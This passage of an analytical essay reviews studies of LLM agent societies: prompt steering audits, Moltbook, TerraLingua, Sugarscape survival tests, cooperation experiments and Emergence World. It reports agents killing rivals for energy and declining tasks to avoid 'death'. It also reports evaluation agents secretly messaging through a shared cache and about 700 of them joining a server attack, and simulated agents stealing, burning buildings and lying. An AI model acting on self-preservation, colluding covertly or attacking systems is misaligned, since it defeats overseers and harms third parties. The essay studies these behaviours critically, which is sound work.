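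Unawareness concerns whether a model recognises the experiment, since a model that recognises a famous experiment may produce the famous result. The researchers compare this to Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unconscious cues from its trainer. They showed six recent models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the instructions from each simulation and asked which social phenomenon the user was studying. The models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases.

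Classic games were the easiest to recognise. None of the ultimatum and dictator games with usable prompts passed, which is a reason for caution about the dictator-game results described earlier. According to the audit, a version of Sugarscape, a well-known simulated world from the 1990s, was also easy to recognise. By contrast, 87.5% passed in the category of open-ended societies, which includes Smallville.

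In a pilot review of 39 papers, models of GPT-4o's generation had recognised 50.8% of the experiments. The researchers conclude that the problem grows as models improve. That is plausible, but the two figures cover different sets of papers, which may account for some of the increase.

Human participants can also work out what an experiment is about. In a 1959 study of hypnosis by the psychologist Martin Orne, the effect appeared only among people who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. With language models, one possible remedy is to use a model trained only on old texts, such as Talkie-13B, because its training data can't include descriptions of later experiments.

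The recognition test, like the interviews in the naming-game dispute, can't show that what a model recognises affects how it plays. To find out whether the hints change behaviour, researchers have to remove them and rerun the simulation.

### What happened without the hints

The researchers did this for five published experiments. In the simplest case, they deleted one sentence from the prompt for a fake-news simulation by Liu and colleagues (2024). In the reproduction, two of 30 agents start with a false story. In each of 20 rounds, every agent talks to three others, updates its memory and decides whether to believe the story. In the original prompt, Liu and colleagues wrote that people often show confirmation bias, a preference for information that fits what they already believe, and told agents to "demonstrate a similar tendency".

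At the end, 56.1% of agents given that sentence believed the story, compared with 32.8% of those without it. Agents given the sentence repeated it in their reasoning and endorsed the story. Those without it often wanted "independent verification" first, or used their knowledge of geography to reject a story about hurricanes at the equator. So the prompt had been counteracting what the model learned in training. But about a third of the agents without the sentence still believed the story, and when the researchers reworded the prompts, the gap shrank from 23.3 to 16.1 percentage points.

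The telephone game gave a similar result. Fifteen agents pass a message along a chain, and the original prompt told them to do it "as accurately as possible". When the researchers deleted those words, the messages lost their original meaning faster, so the accuracy reported in the original study came partly from that instruction.

Deleting a sentence from the prompt may not be enough to hide the theory behind an experiment. Cisneros-Velarde (2024) tested social balance, a theory about which patterns of friendship are stable, associated with the psychologist Fritz Heider. In the version tested, a group of three is balanced if all are friends, if two friends share an enemy, or if all are enemies. The prompt told each agent who liked whom and asked whether its new opinion of a particular agent would be negative or positive. All the models in the recognition test identified the theory from this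 prompt, and agents often mentioned Heider's theory in their reasoning.

In the new version, agents had names and personalities, had to work out from conversation who liked whom, and described their own opinions freely. The share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. An agent whose two friends were enemies of each other typically remarked on the awkwardness but stayed friends with both. The agents in Smallville were similarly agreeable, which Park and colleagues suspected came from instruction tuning.

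*The PIMMUR Principles* concludes that the original agents were acting out a theory they had recognised. I think the evidence for this is weaker than the drop suggests. In an ablation, giving agents different personalities lowered the share by 14 points, about half of the total fall. Hiding the theory also meant hiding facts, so an agent that wanted balanced relationships could fail because it had misjudged who disliked whom. The measurement changed too, from a one-word answer to a program's sentiment score for a description.

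Some balance also remained. Each of the three agents has an opinion of the other two, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible starting patterns. If friendship and enmity have to be mutual, only five of these, or about 8%, are balanced. The rise to 34.4% could simply be due to agents liking everybody, which also produces balanced groups.

The reproduction of the herd effect is similarly hard to interpret. In the original study, GPT-4o-mini answered multiple-choice questions after reading which answers other agents had chosen. In the reproduction, it had to infer their opinions from a conversation, and it switched to their answer less often. Recognition may have contributed to the original result, but the drop could also be due to a conversation showing the other agents' opinions less clearly than a list of answers.

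### A pattern that survived

The fifth experiment, by De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023), simulated a growing social network. Agents joined one at a time, and each newcomer chose up to three friends from those already there. In the original, newcomers saw a list of each agent's name and number of friends. A few agents became very popular, while most had few friends.

That prompt almost suggests the answer, because the number of friends is almost the only difference between agents. The researchers removed the friend counts, gave the agents personalities and had each newcomer chat with every existing member. The newcomer then wrote a one-sentence impression of each member and used these impressions to choose friends.

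Popularity remained just as unevenly spread. Researchers usually describe such a spread with a power law, in which the share of agents with k friends is proportional to k^−α when k is large. A smaller α means that very popular agents are more common. The original design gave α = 1.90 and the new one 2.13, a difference well within the margin of error. A statistical test could not rule out a power law for either design, though with 300 agents the test could easily miss a departure from one.

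The new prompt doesn't mention popularity, so the pattern is emergent, unlike the spread of fake news in the original study. The experiment doesn't show what caused it. Copies of one model may tend to choose the same kinds of personality, in which case newcomers would keep choosing the same friends without knowing that others had done so. Agents that arrive early also have more chances to be chosen.

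### How far to trust the audit

The audit's average of 50.6% for steering depends heavily on which models the researchers picked as judges, since GPT-5.6-Terra found steering in 72.0% of prompts and Gemini-3.7-Flash in only 26.9%. The models differed less in how often they recognised experiments, with rates between 60.4% and 72.0%.

To check the judgements about steering, the researchers compared them with human verdicts on 33 simulations from 20 papers. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

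κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which two judges agree and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The six models scored between 0.24 and 0.61, with an average of 0.49. If chance agreement were 50%, that average would mean a model and a person agreed in about three quarters of cases.

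The models were stricter than the human judges. They often flagged personality traits in prompts, even though their instructions listed personas as acceptable. The 50.6% figure is therefore probably somewhat too high for the prompts the models read, although the unpublished prompts may be worse.

The reproductions don't show how many of the other simulations would fail in the same way, because the five studies were not a random sample. The researchers chose studies that broke Minimal-Control or Unawareness, had published their code and claimed to resemble human behaviour, which is a sensible way to show that hints can produce a result. The models named in the paper date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may respond differently to the same hints.

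The audit also accepts that researchers may prompt a motive when they want to study its effects. Making most agents selfish would spoil a general study of how agents contribute to a common fund, but it would be fine in a study of how selfish agents behave. By this standard, Altera could legitimately give three influencers opinions about taxes, because it was studying how the influencers would affect the other citizens.

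The principles also don't apply to studies that only describe what a group of machines does, without comparing it to a human society. But researchers who attribute a behaviour to the agents still need to check whether someone requested it in the prompt.

### Moltbook and its owners

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum meant only for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Thousands of people, rather than a few researchers, wrote the prompts for its agents. Most of what we know about its first two weeks comes from *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026).

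People set up their agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program. A file called SOUL.md holds each agent's personality, including its interests and tone, much like a persona in Smallville. Moltbook supplied another file, SKILL.md, with instructions for using the site and suggested topics, such as "start a discussion about AI/agent life". A timer called the heartbeat activates the agent at intervals of four hours or more. The agent then reads new posts, decides whether to write something and goes idle again. Its owner can also tell it to post at any time.

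Within days, agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, planning a secret language and declaring humanity obsolete. Some joined a religion called Crustafarianism, based on crabs and moulting. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity".

Much of this was less impressive than it looked. The security company Wiz found that Moltbook's database was unprotected and that the site's 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts. The news site 404 Media reported that people could post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most popular screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. Even so, Meta bought Moltbook in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

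### Telling owners from agents by the clock

Li tried to separate human-driven from autonomous posting by looking at when agents posted. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who intervenes makes the intervals uneven. Li measured the unevenness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap.

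For example, two agents could both wait four hours on average. If the first has gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours, its standard deviation is 0.63 hours and its coefficient is 0.16. If the second has gaps of 1, 1, 2, 1 and 15 hours, its standard deviation is 5.5 hours and its coefficient is 1.4. Li counted agents with coefficients below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as influenced by people.

Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest as in between. The other 46,094 agents, 82% of the total, had posted too rarely to classify.

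I don't think these percentages are reliable, because agents don't have to post at every heartbeat. If an agent posts with probability p each time it wakes, the coefficient is √(1 − p), so an agent that posts half the time has a coefficient of 0.71 even if its owner never intervenes. It would have to post on more than three quarters of its heartbeats to be classified as autonomous.

An outage can also make an agent look human-influenced under this method. The site went offline on 31 January after the security breach and returned on 3 February. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, but the times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. Li reports removing gaps of less than a second but mentions no correction for the outage. An agent with twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one of 68 hours would score about 1.9, well above the threshold for human influence.

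Li's main check on the method uses the same shutdown. Every agent needed new login details afterwards, and 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that agents run by people came back first. But the share of autonomous agents also jumped, from 9.2% just before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and Li gives a contradictory explanation for this, that heartbeat-driven agents came back first. Also, an owner who quickly logs an agent back in may not be writing its posts.

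*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) found much less human influence with the same threshold. In its different sample of Moltbook agents, 20.1% scored above 1.0. A stricter method that combined several signs of human timing flagged 8.8%.

The clearest case of human control involved comments, which Li left out of the timing measure. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the first part of the study, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes this to coordinated scripts.

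### Where the famous posts came from

Li then searched for the earliest post on each of six themes that had drawn public attention, and checked how that post's author usually timed posts. The table's third column shows how many times smaller each theme's share of content was after the restart than before the breach.

| Theme | Timing of first author | Fall after restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
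| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5 times | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9 times | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5 times | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2 times | Probably human |
| "My human" | Unknown | 3.9 times | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6 times | Unclear |

No theme started with a clearly autonomous agent, but this could easily be due to chance. Only four of the first authors had a timing score, and 15.3% of scored agents counted as autonomous, so four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

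The falls after the restart are also hard to interpret. Li takes them as a sign that a theme needed human effort, but topics on any forum lose popularity over time. Use of the phrase "my human" fell more than most, and Li's explanation for that fall doesn't involve any change in what owners did. The searches were also crude. A post counted as hostile if it contained the words "humans are", so a post that praised humans could have qualified.

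Li thought the style of the first post about consciousness was too sophisticated for an agent without human help. The post discussed error correction in quantum computers, brains and AI, and language models write this sort of text easily. The site had also suggested discussions of AI life, so an agent could have arrived at the topic by following SKILL.md.

Stewart's tracing of individual screenshots is better evidence that people staged some of the famous posts. We may never know about most of the others. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) points out that an owner could have produced any given post with a private instruction, which outsiders can't see. Timing can show whether this happened only in special cases, such as when an agent responds to an event faster than a person could have typed the instruction.

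Timing can help show when an owner intervened, but even a perfect version of Li's method would miss how much the owner had written beforehand, which is a large part of the human contribution. If an owner wrote "you want to found a religion" in SOUL.md and never touched the agent again, the agent would preach at regular intervals and its timing would look fully autonomous, although its motive came from the owner. Lee and colleagues suggest that when agents have little autonomy, any society they form is really a society of their operators.

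### Whether the agents influenced one another

Moltbook's overall statistics look much like those of a human forum. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents. They found that activity was very unevenly spread, as it is among people, and that attention to posts faded in a similar way. Unlike on human forums, comments grew more slowly than upvotes as posts became more popular.

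The conversations were shallow. In Li's data, 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post instead of to another comment. When one agent commented on another's posts, the second agent commented on the first's posts in only about 1% of cases, compared with 20 to 30% in typical human networks. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) examined 2.19 million posts from 60 days and found that 62.8% were commands for creating or moving digital tokens. Among the rest, comments were at least related to the posts they answered.

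Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents changed in response to one another. They measured how close two posts were in meaning, much as the harness in Smallville did with memories. Then they split each agent's history into blocks of ten posts and compared the three with the best scores from other agents' votes to the three with the worst. If agents learn from approval, the next ten posts should move towards the successful ones and away from the failures. The measure was:

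net progress = (change in distance from the worst posts) − (change in distance from the best posts)

A positive number means the agent adapted. The average was about zero, and the results looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. They also compared 20 of an agent's posts from before it commented on another post with 20 from afterwards. The agent's writing moved no closer to the post it had commented on than to a random post from the same day.

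Agents that posted more changed less, and no group of agents stayed influential for long. Li and colleagues suggest that what an agent writes about depends on its model or initial prompt rather than on its interactions with other agents. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) found that post length varied 36% less within a Moltbook account than within a Reddit account, as one would expect if each agent kept working from the same instructions.

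The lack of adaptation may be weak evidence of what agents would do if they had the chance to adapt. An upvote can affect an agent's next post only if the harness includes it in the prompt, which it may not have done. In the naming game, by contrast, every prompt listed the agent's recent successes and failures, and the agents adjusted quickly.

*MoltNet* (2026) reports more social influence. Agents responded to social rewards and came to write in templates specific to each community. This may be compatible with the lack of lasting change, since an agent can copy the format of posts it has just read and not use it later. But an owner who sees a post do well may also tell the agent to write another like it, and the public posts look the same either way.

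## TerraLingua and Sugarscape: worlds without an assigned goal

Researchers who build a closed world know the full prompt, whereas outsiders can't read the private instructions that Moltbook's owners gave their agents. The researchers can also remove the goal from the prompt to see what the agents do without one. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, removes the goal in a world where agents can starve, have offspring and leave writing behind.

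### Life on the grid

The world is a grid of 50 by 50 cells. Twenty agents start in random places with 50 units of energy and 100 steps to live. In each step, an agent takes one action and loses one unit of energy. It dies when its energy or time runs out. It gains energy by walking onto food, which in the standard set-up is scarce and found in only a few areas.

An agent can move, give energy to a neighbour, take energy from one, or spend 50 units to produce an offspring. It can also create an *artifact*, a named piece of text that lies in a cell until it expires or an agent destroys it. Other agents that enter the cell can read the text, rewrite it or carry it away. An artifact can last forever, so later generations can build on texts by agents they never met.

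All the agents run the same fairly small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They differ in their personality scores, which the harness prints in each prompt with an explanation. A score of −0.8 for agreeableness, for example, means a critical and aggressive agent. Offspring inherit their parent's scores with random changes. A run ends after 3,000 steps or when the last agent dies.

### Three endings for one prompt

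Every system prompt explained the rules of the world. In the standard condition, it ended with a few lines that gave agents "no set goal" and let them choose their own. The listed options were to explore, survive, cooperate, compete, fight or uncover the world's hidden mechanics. In a second condition, the researchers deleted these lines. In a third, they replaced them with a paragraph describing the agent as driven by a desire to create and innovate. They ran each condition five times.

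| Ending of the prompt | Steps until the population died out or the run ended | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choose your own goals | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Nothing | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Create and innovate | 108 | 9.6 |

The creative societies died because they did not replace their founders. No agent can live longer than 100 steps, so a population that lasts 108 steps has barely outlived its first generation. An agent that gets no extra energy starves by step 50, and producing offspring takes as much energy as an agent has at birth, so a society needs a steady supply of food to survive. The creative agents spent a large share of their actions rewriting artifacts. Agents get only one action per step, so they could not move towards food while revising. The study recorded about one birth for every 55 agents.

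The creative prompt included a sentence about balancing survival with creative expression, but most of it was about novelty, experimentation and risk, and the agents acted on that emphasis. They also produced less in total than their individual output suggests. Just over 20 agents averaged 9.6 artifacts each, or about 200 altogether, whereas a single run in this world can produce thousands.

Deleting the standard ending had almost no effect on survival. With five runs per condition and large differences between runs, 1,590 and 1,671 steps are practically the same. The agents kept eating and having offspring without the word "survive" in a list of options, but they wrote less than half as much.

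Removing the invitation to explore may explain this, but the deleted lines also hinted that there were "artifact effects" to discover. Artifacts in this world only display text, yet one agent made an "Energy Sharing Hub" with the instruction to activate it to transfer 10 units. The hint would give agents a reason to make such artifacts.

*TerraLingua* concludes that a society needs moderate motivation, because too much destabilises it and too little suppresses creativity. The experiment can't establish this, because it tested only one wording at each level and the wordings differed in content as well as strength. An equally forceful paragraph about raising offspring might have produced a long-lived population with few artifacts.

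Besides motivation, the information agents received affected survival. Populations lasted longest, 2,251 steps on average, when agents could write artifacts but never see them. When agents received a record of their last 20 steps instead of just the last step, the average fell to 755. The researchers suspect that longer prompts overloaded the model. If so, some of these societies died out because their agents made poor decisions, whatever their motives were.

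### Norms, jobs and manifestos

A run produces far more text than a person can read, so the researchers used a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they call the AI Anthropologist. After the run, it read each agent's log and labelled what the agent did from a fixed list. The list covered single events such as a birth, longer behaviours such as foraging, and patterns such as specialisation. Claude had to support every label with an exact quotation, and in a second pass it checked the labels against the log.

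To find groups, a program scored the links between each pair of agents: 0.1 for seeing each other, 0.5 for a message, 1 for a gift or theft of energy, 5 for handing over an artifact and 10 for being parent and child. It then looked for clusters of closely linked agents, and Claude labelled the combined log of each cluster. Because gifts and thefts scored the same, a group may include agents that stole from each other.

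Agents shared energy in every condition, and open conflict was rare. The researchers attribute this to fine-tuning, which makes models cooperative. In one exception, an agent left a warning that food was sparse in the south, and wrote in its reasoning that it hoped others would stay away and leave it "a clear path".

The clearest reaction to a wrong came early in one run, when an agent called being11 repeatedly took energy from being14. The victim took some back and announced that it would defend itself if necessary. The thief then moved north to avoid conflict, and the victim warned of countermeasures against any hostile action. This exchange is closer to a norm than most of what the study counts as one, because Claude's definition, "shared rules or standards of behavior", doesn't require anyone to react to a violation. By that looser definition, norms were most common where agents couldn't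 read artifacts, at 0.63 per group. So agents could spread rules by talking, although the researchers suspect such rules did not last.

Division of labour was weakest in the same condition, which suggests that written plans helped agents split up the work. One plan divided the map into northern, southern, eastern and western zones. Another, the "trait_strategies_guide", proposed sending agents with high openness into unknown areas and leaving safety measures to those with high neuroticism. The agents devised this allocation themselves, but they based it on the personality scores in their prompts.

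At step 2,603 of one long run, an agent wrote an artifact ordering all beings to report to a certain cell and threatening "decisive action" against those who did not. From step 2,664, other agents wrote artifacts declaring independence, one of which called mandates outdated. At step 2,790, a new command threatened destruction for unauthorised collaboration. The study does not report how many agents obeyed or how many suffered for refusing, so the conflict may have been limited to what the agents wrote. The rebels' main demand, that entities should "seek their own goals", closely resembles the line in their system prompt about being free to choose their own goals.

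A result from another part of the study raises doubts about using a model as the judge. A smaller Claude model traced which artifacts had built on earlier ones. In the standard condition, the longest chain in a run averaged 175 artifacts. When agents could not see artifacts, it still averaged 51. Some of those links may be real, because agents could remember or announce what they had written. But the judge probably also linked texts that were merely similar, since copies of one model often write alike. The researchers announce a comparison with human assessments but report no results from it.

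The claim that plentiful food made agents more aggressive is also uncertain. Those agents had the longer record of past steps too, so either change could have made them more aggressive.

### Eating, killing and refusing in Sugarscape

The creative agents in *TerraLingua* neglected their own survival. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) examines whether agents put survival first when nobody asks them to. It adapts Sugarscape, a simulation in which simple programs gather food on a grid. The agents use two units of energy to move and one to stay put, and they gain 50 from each food source. They can also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The system prompt lists these rules, including that an agent whose energy drops below zero will "die", but sets no goal.

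With plenty of food and no option to share or attack, agents running GPT-4o-mini multiplied exponentially over 200 steps. Most reproduced soon after they had enough energy. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as an intrinsic drive, but "reproduce" was one of six available moves. An agent that picked its moves at random would also reproduce about one time in six whenever it had the energy, and the study doesn't compare its agents with random ones.

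The more dramatic results come from two tests of extreme danger. In the first, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. By killing the other, an agent could gain at most 20 units, enough to stand still for 20 more steps. One agent messaged its neighbour: "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The researchers then repeated the test with one sentence added to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game."

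In the second test, the prompt did contain a goal, to collect a treasure in the north within 20 steps. The path was safe in one version and led through poison in the other, where agents were warned that stepping on the poison would soon kill them.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked in a "game" | Obeyed on the safe route | Obeyed on the poisoned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
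| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that pre-training on human text gives models habits of self-preservation. This is plausible, because people in stories and news reports usually try to stay alive. The differences between models under the same prompt also show that training matters. But if a single survival instinct explained the results of both tests, the models that killed to survive should also have avoided the poison. Only GPT-4o clearly did both. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but entered the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused the poison, but in the first test it gave energy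 away in 83% of trials.

Refusing the poison may not show self-preservation, since an agent that wanted only the treasure would also have no reason to enter if the poison would kill it first. Agents that obeyed on the poisoned route typically made about half as much progress north as those on the safe route, so the poison may have killed many of them before they reached the treasure.

The prompt also uses the words "die" and "kill", which could lead a model to continue a familiar story about starving rivals. In preliminary tests, the researchers replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack" and saw similar behaviour. But they kept "die". *TerraLingua* also used it, even in the condition with no motivational text, so neither study shows what agents do when running out of energy is described neutrally, such as leaving the grid.

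Models may also know the scenario, since they easily recognised a version of Sugarscape in the audit of 576 simulations. Masumori and Ikegami take the effect of the "game" sentence as a sign that GPT-4o's attacks reflected genuine survival instincts rather than strategic play. The sentence could equally have shifted the model from text about starvation to text about games, in which killing a fellow player for a few more turns is less expected. Attacks also fell from five in six trials to one in six, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

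The safest conclusion is that some of these models had learned to treat death in a prompt as something to avoid, at least in some settings. How far they went to avoid it depended on the model and the prompt's wording.

### Cooperation that nobody requested

Three studies from 2026 left out a different instruction, the request to cooperate. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, gave groups of three agents a shared text store and the ability to send messages. In each of 100 cycles the agents started with no memory, so they had to work out from the store and their inboxes what they had been doing. After every cycle the harness damaged the stored text, replacing letters and digits with a probability that rose with the entry's age. With the settings in the paper, the curve is:

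p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5(a − 10)))

Here a is the age in cycles. The probability is about 8% at five cycles and 50% at ten. The harness deletes an entry once the probability reaches 95%, at about 16 cycles, so a word can last longer than that only if agents keep copying it.

In ten runs with mixtures of Claude, Kimi and Gemini models, the agents built up stories and imaginary worlds of 75,000 to 149,000 words. Invented names such as "Aetheria" stayed in use well beyond 16 cycles. Jones and Hauert set aside words that appeared in more than one run, since the models might tend to produce these anyway. The groups developed different ways of storing text. Some kept adding to a few long entries, while others wrote structured reports that the next cycle's agents read.

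This is good evidence that a group whose members remember nothing can keep a tradition going. It's weaker evidence of spontaneous cooperation, because one tool's description was "Discover agents you can collaborate with". Jones and Hauert also never ran the system without decay, so they can't say whether the need to rescue text from damage produced the tradition.

In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) had five copies of one model each predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. An agent could test only a few inputs per function, eight in the main comparison, and its score depended only on its own predictions. The prompt included one sentence about a shared message board but did not mention partners or the fact that all five agents had the same eight functions. By pooling their results,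 the agents could have 40 observations of each function instead of eight.

The researchers tested 13 models, with ten runs each. GPT-6 Astra agents posted about 35 messages per run, Gemini 4 Argon agents 29 and GPT-6.1 Sol agents 28. GPT-6 Luna and three of the four Claude models posted none. The score is 1 / (1 + error), so 1 is perfect, and always guessing zero scores about 0.5. Only three models gained much from the board. Sol's score rose by about 0.11, Astra's by about 0.10, and Argon's from 0.629 to 0.943. For a single function, Argon's improvement would mean cutting the average squared error from 0.59 to 0.06.

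In one run the researchers examined closely, Argon agents coordinated before using up their tests. One asked the others to "HOLD your queries" until it had screened the inputs, and they then tested different points. Astra agents given the same functions began sharing results only after using seven of their eight tests.

Eichhorn and colleagues compare this with human social learning, in which people rely more on others when learning alone is difficult and when others face similar problems. The results fit the second condition better. Counting only posts made after agents had first read a colleague's message, Sol agents with 16 tests per function wrote about 32 posts per run when they had all their functions in common and about 8 when they had none in common. The results fit the first condition only partly. Sol and Astra posted less with 32 tests per function than with 8 or 16, as expected,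 but they also posted less with only 4, when they needed help most.

These agents were prompted to seek a high score, and messages could help them get it. They chose on their own to communicate, but that doesn't show that they valued company or one another's success. The differences between models could reflect skill at spotting useful exchanges as much as willingness to help.

Agents sometimes find unintended ways to communicate. Eichhorn and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which agents in supposedly separate OpenAI evaluations discovered a shared software cache and left messages for each other in its directory names. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform.

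In a similar experiment, the researchers removed the message board and put a shared folder in the agents' workspace without telling them about it. The folder contained a request for data from a fictitious "Agent 006". Sol and Astra agents wrote messages there in every run with four or eight tests per function. Luna agents never replied, although 149 of 150 saw the request. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate. The request therefore largely served as an instruction to cooperate, and agents found it because they had been given a general instruction to explore the whole workspace.

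Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, went further and gave agents no sign that others existed. Four agents each received a short arithmetic task and a store for intermediate results. The prompt described the store as part of the agent's own workspace, but all four shared it. Two of the agents each held half of one problem. In one case, one agent had to add the digits of 861298 to get C_B, the other had to add the digits of 659838 to get C_A, and both had to report C_A times C_B, though neither had the other's number.

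Both agents looked in the store and found it empty. One saved C_B = 34 and the other C_A = 39. When they looked again, each found the value it was missing, and both submitted 1,326. With GPT-6 Astra, both agents gave the right answer in 48 of 50 such trials. A second researcher, who rebuilt the experiment from a written description, got 50 of 50.

In a follow-up, the researchers gave each agent a private store without changing the prompt. Joint successes fell from 49 of 50 to none in the original system and from 47 to none in the rebuilt one. This confirms that the agents had passed answers through the shared store, which the design made almost certain. More surprisingly, deleting the clause "check your workspace again before submitting" from the prompt reduced joint successes from 49 to 1 and from 47 to 0. Without the clause, no Astra agent listed the store's contents again after its partner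 had saved a value, and fewer agents saved values.

Claude Haiku 4.5 also succeeded with the clause in 30 of 40 valid trials. Claude Sonnet 5 and the three Gemini models almost never succeeded, mostly because they did not write down their half. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents never wrote down theirs in 100 trials of the original system. But when the researchers put the missing values in the store beforehand, both Gemini agents found the right answer in all 50 trials. The models therefore differed more in how reliably they took and checked notes than in how well they could use what they found.

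Nothing suggests that the agents were trying to help one another. The researchers searched the recorded reasoning of 381 agents that had read another agent's entry and found a reference to some other party in only 21 cases, none of them among the 100 Astra agents. Two agents that each keep notes for themselves can solve a joint problem if they happen to use the same notebook. This may not reassure anyone running many agents on shared systems, since information spreads whether or not an agent means to share it.

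### What is left when the goal is gone

The *TerraLingua* runs without motivational text kept most of the prompt, including the agents' personality scores. One of these was "fertility", which the prompt explained as a desire to reproduce. Scores ranged from 0.5 to 1, where 1 meant extremely high, so the prompt gave every agent at least a moderate desire for offspring. This makes it less surprising that these populations lasted as long as those with the motivational text. The researchers had also added scores for honesty and dominance to counteract the cooperative habits of fine-tuned models, so some of the agents' ambition came from the prompt too.

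The rules also give agents reasons to act. Whatever its goals, an agent that loses energy every step must find food to keep acting. The available actions narrow its choices further. Each reply in Masumori and Ikegami's simulation had a line for naming an agent to attack, so the model had to respond to the option of killing at every step, even if only by leaving the line blank.

Names also matter. *TerraLingua*'s prompt describes taking energy as stealing, which presents the agent that does it as a thief. In Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment, the task text gave both agents the labels C_A and C_B, so each knew which entry to look for without agreeing on a name with its partner.

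An agent may do nothing when more of its prompt is removed, so removing it doesn't necessarily reveal what the agent wants. Jones and Hauert found that to keep their agents active, they had to include an order such as "Explore and play!" as well as calling them curious and creative. Without a task, an agent tended to check its inbox and the store, find nothing there and conclude that it had no work to do.

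## Emergence World: the same prompts given to different models

*TerraLingua* kept one model and changed the prompt. Emergence AI, a New York company that builds AI agents for businesses, instead gave the same prompts to different models in a study published in May 2026. It set up five copies of a simulated town with ten agents each and ran them for 15 days. One town ran entirely on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one on Grok 4.1 Fast, one on Gemini 3 Flash and one on GPT-5-mini. The fifth had three Grok agents, three Gemini agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents.

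Everything else was meant to be identical. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes each town as having more than 40 locations, the same ten characters and the same catalogue of over 120 tools, which are named commands an agent can call. The towns followed New York's clock and weather, and agents could read live news. Each agent started with three credits, the local currency.

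### Hunger, jobs and prohibitions

The most pressing motive in the prompt was the need for energy. Energy fell constantly, and the prompt showed the warning "YOU WILL DIE if it reaches 0%" beside the current level. To recharge, an agent had to go home and pay in credits. To earn credits, it had to present its recent achievements at a place called Victory Arch, where the other agents voted on who deserved a grant. It could also ask a neighbour for credits or steal them. Agents could also die by a vote at the town hall.

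Each character also had a job with a paragraph of instructions, some of them combative. Anchor, the conflict mediator, was to "manufacture productive conflict", if necessary through "physical confrontations". Flora, the resource strategist, was to design an economy that punished inaction, and could use her resources to "destabilize rivals". Lovely, the community anchor, was described as "the city's memory and conscience".

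The prompt put its prohibitions next to the actions they covered. It explained how to steal credits and added that theft "is illegal, risky and may damage your relationships". Agents also had to maintain a level of influence, and the prompt listed punching as one way to raise it, followed by the sentence "Physical violence is criminal."

*EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own account of the experiment, stresses that the environment as a whole had no goal. The agents, however, had jobs and needs, and every prompt ended with an "ultimate goal" to live, thrive and find fulfilment. The experiment therefore shows how different models respond to the same instructions, not what agents do without a goal.

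Flora, for example, behaved differently in each town. In the Claude town, she proposed an "Inaction Tax" on the first day, and six other agents voted it through. In the Grok town, she threatened Anchor about "tax evaders" and stole his credits, a little over an hour after the town's first punch. In the mixed town, where she ran on Gemini, she burned down buildings.

### Who survived and who broke the law

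The crimes in this table are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson. The crime totals come from the company's account, and the other columns come from the paper. The last column counts lies that the researchers confirmed against the town's records.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Governance, as labelled in the paper | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
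| Claude | 10 | 0 | Strong | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Moderate | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Fragile | 15 | 12 |
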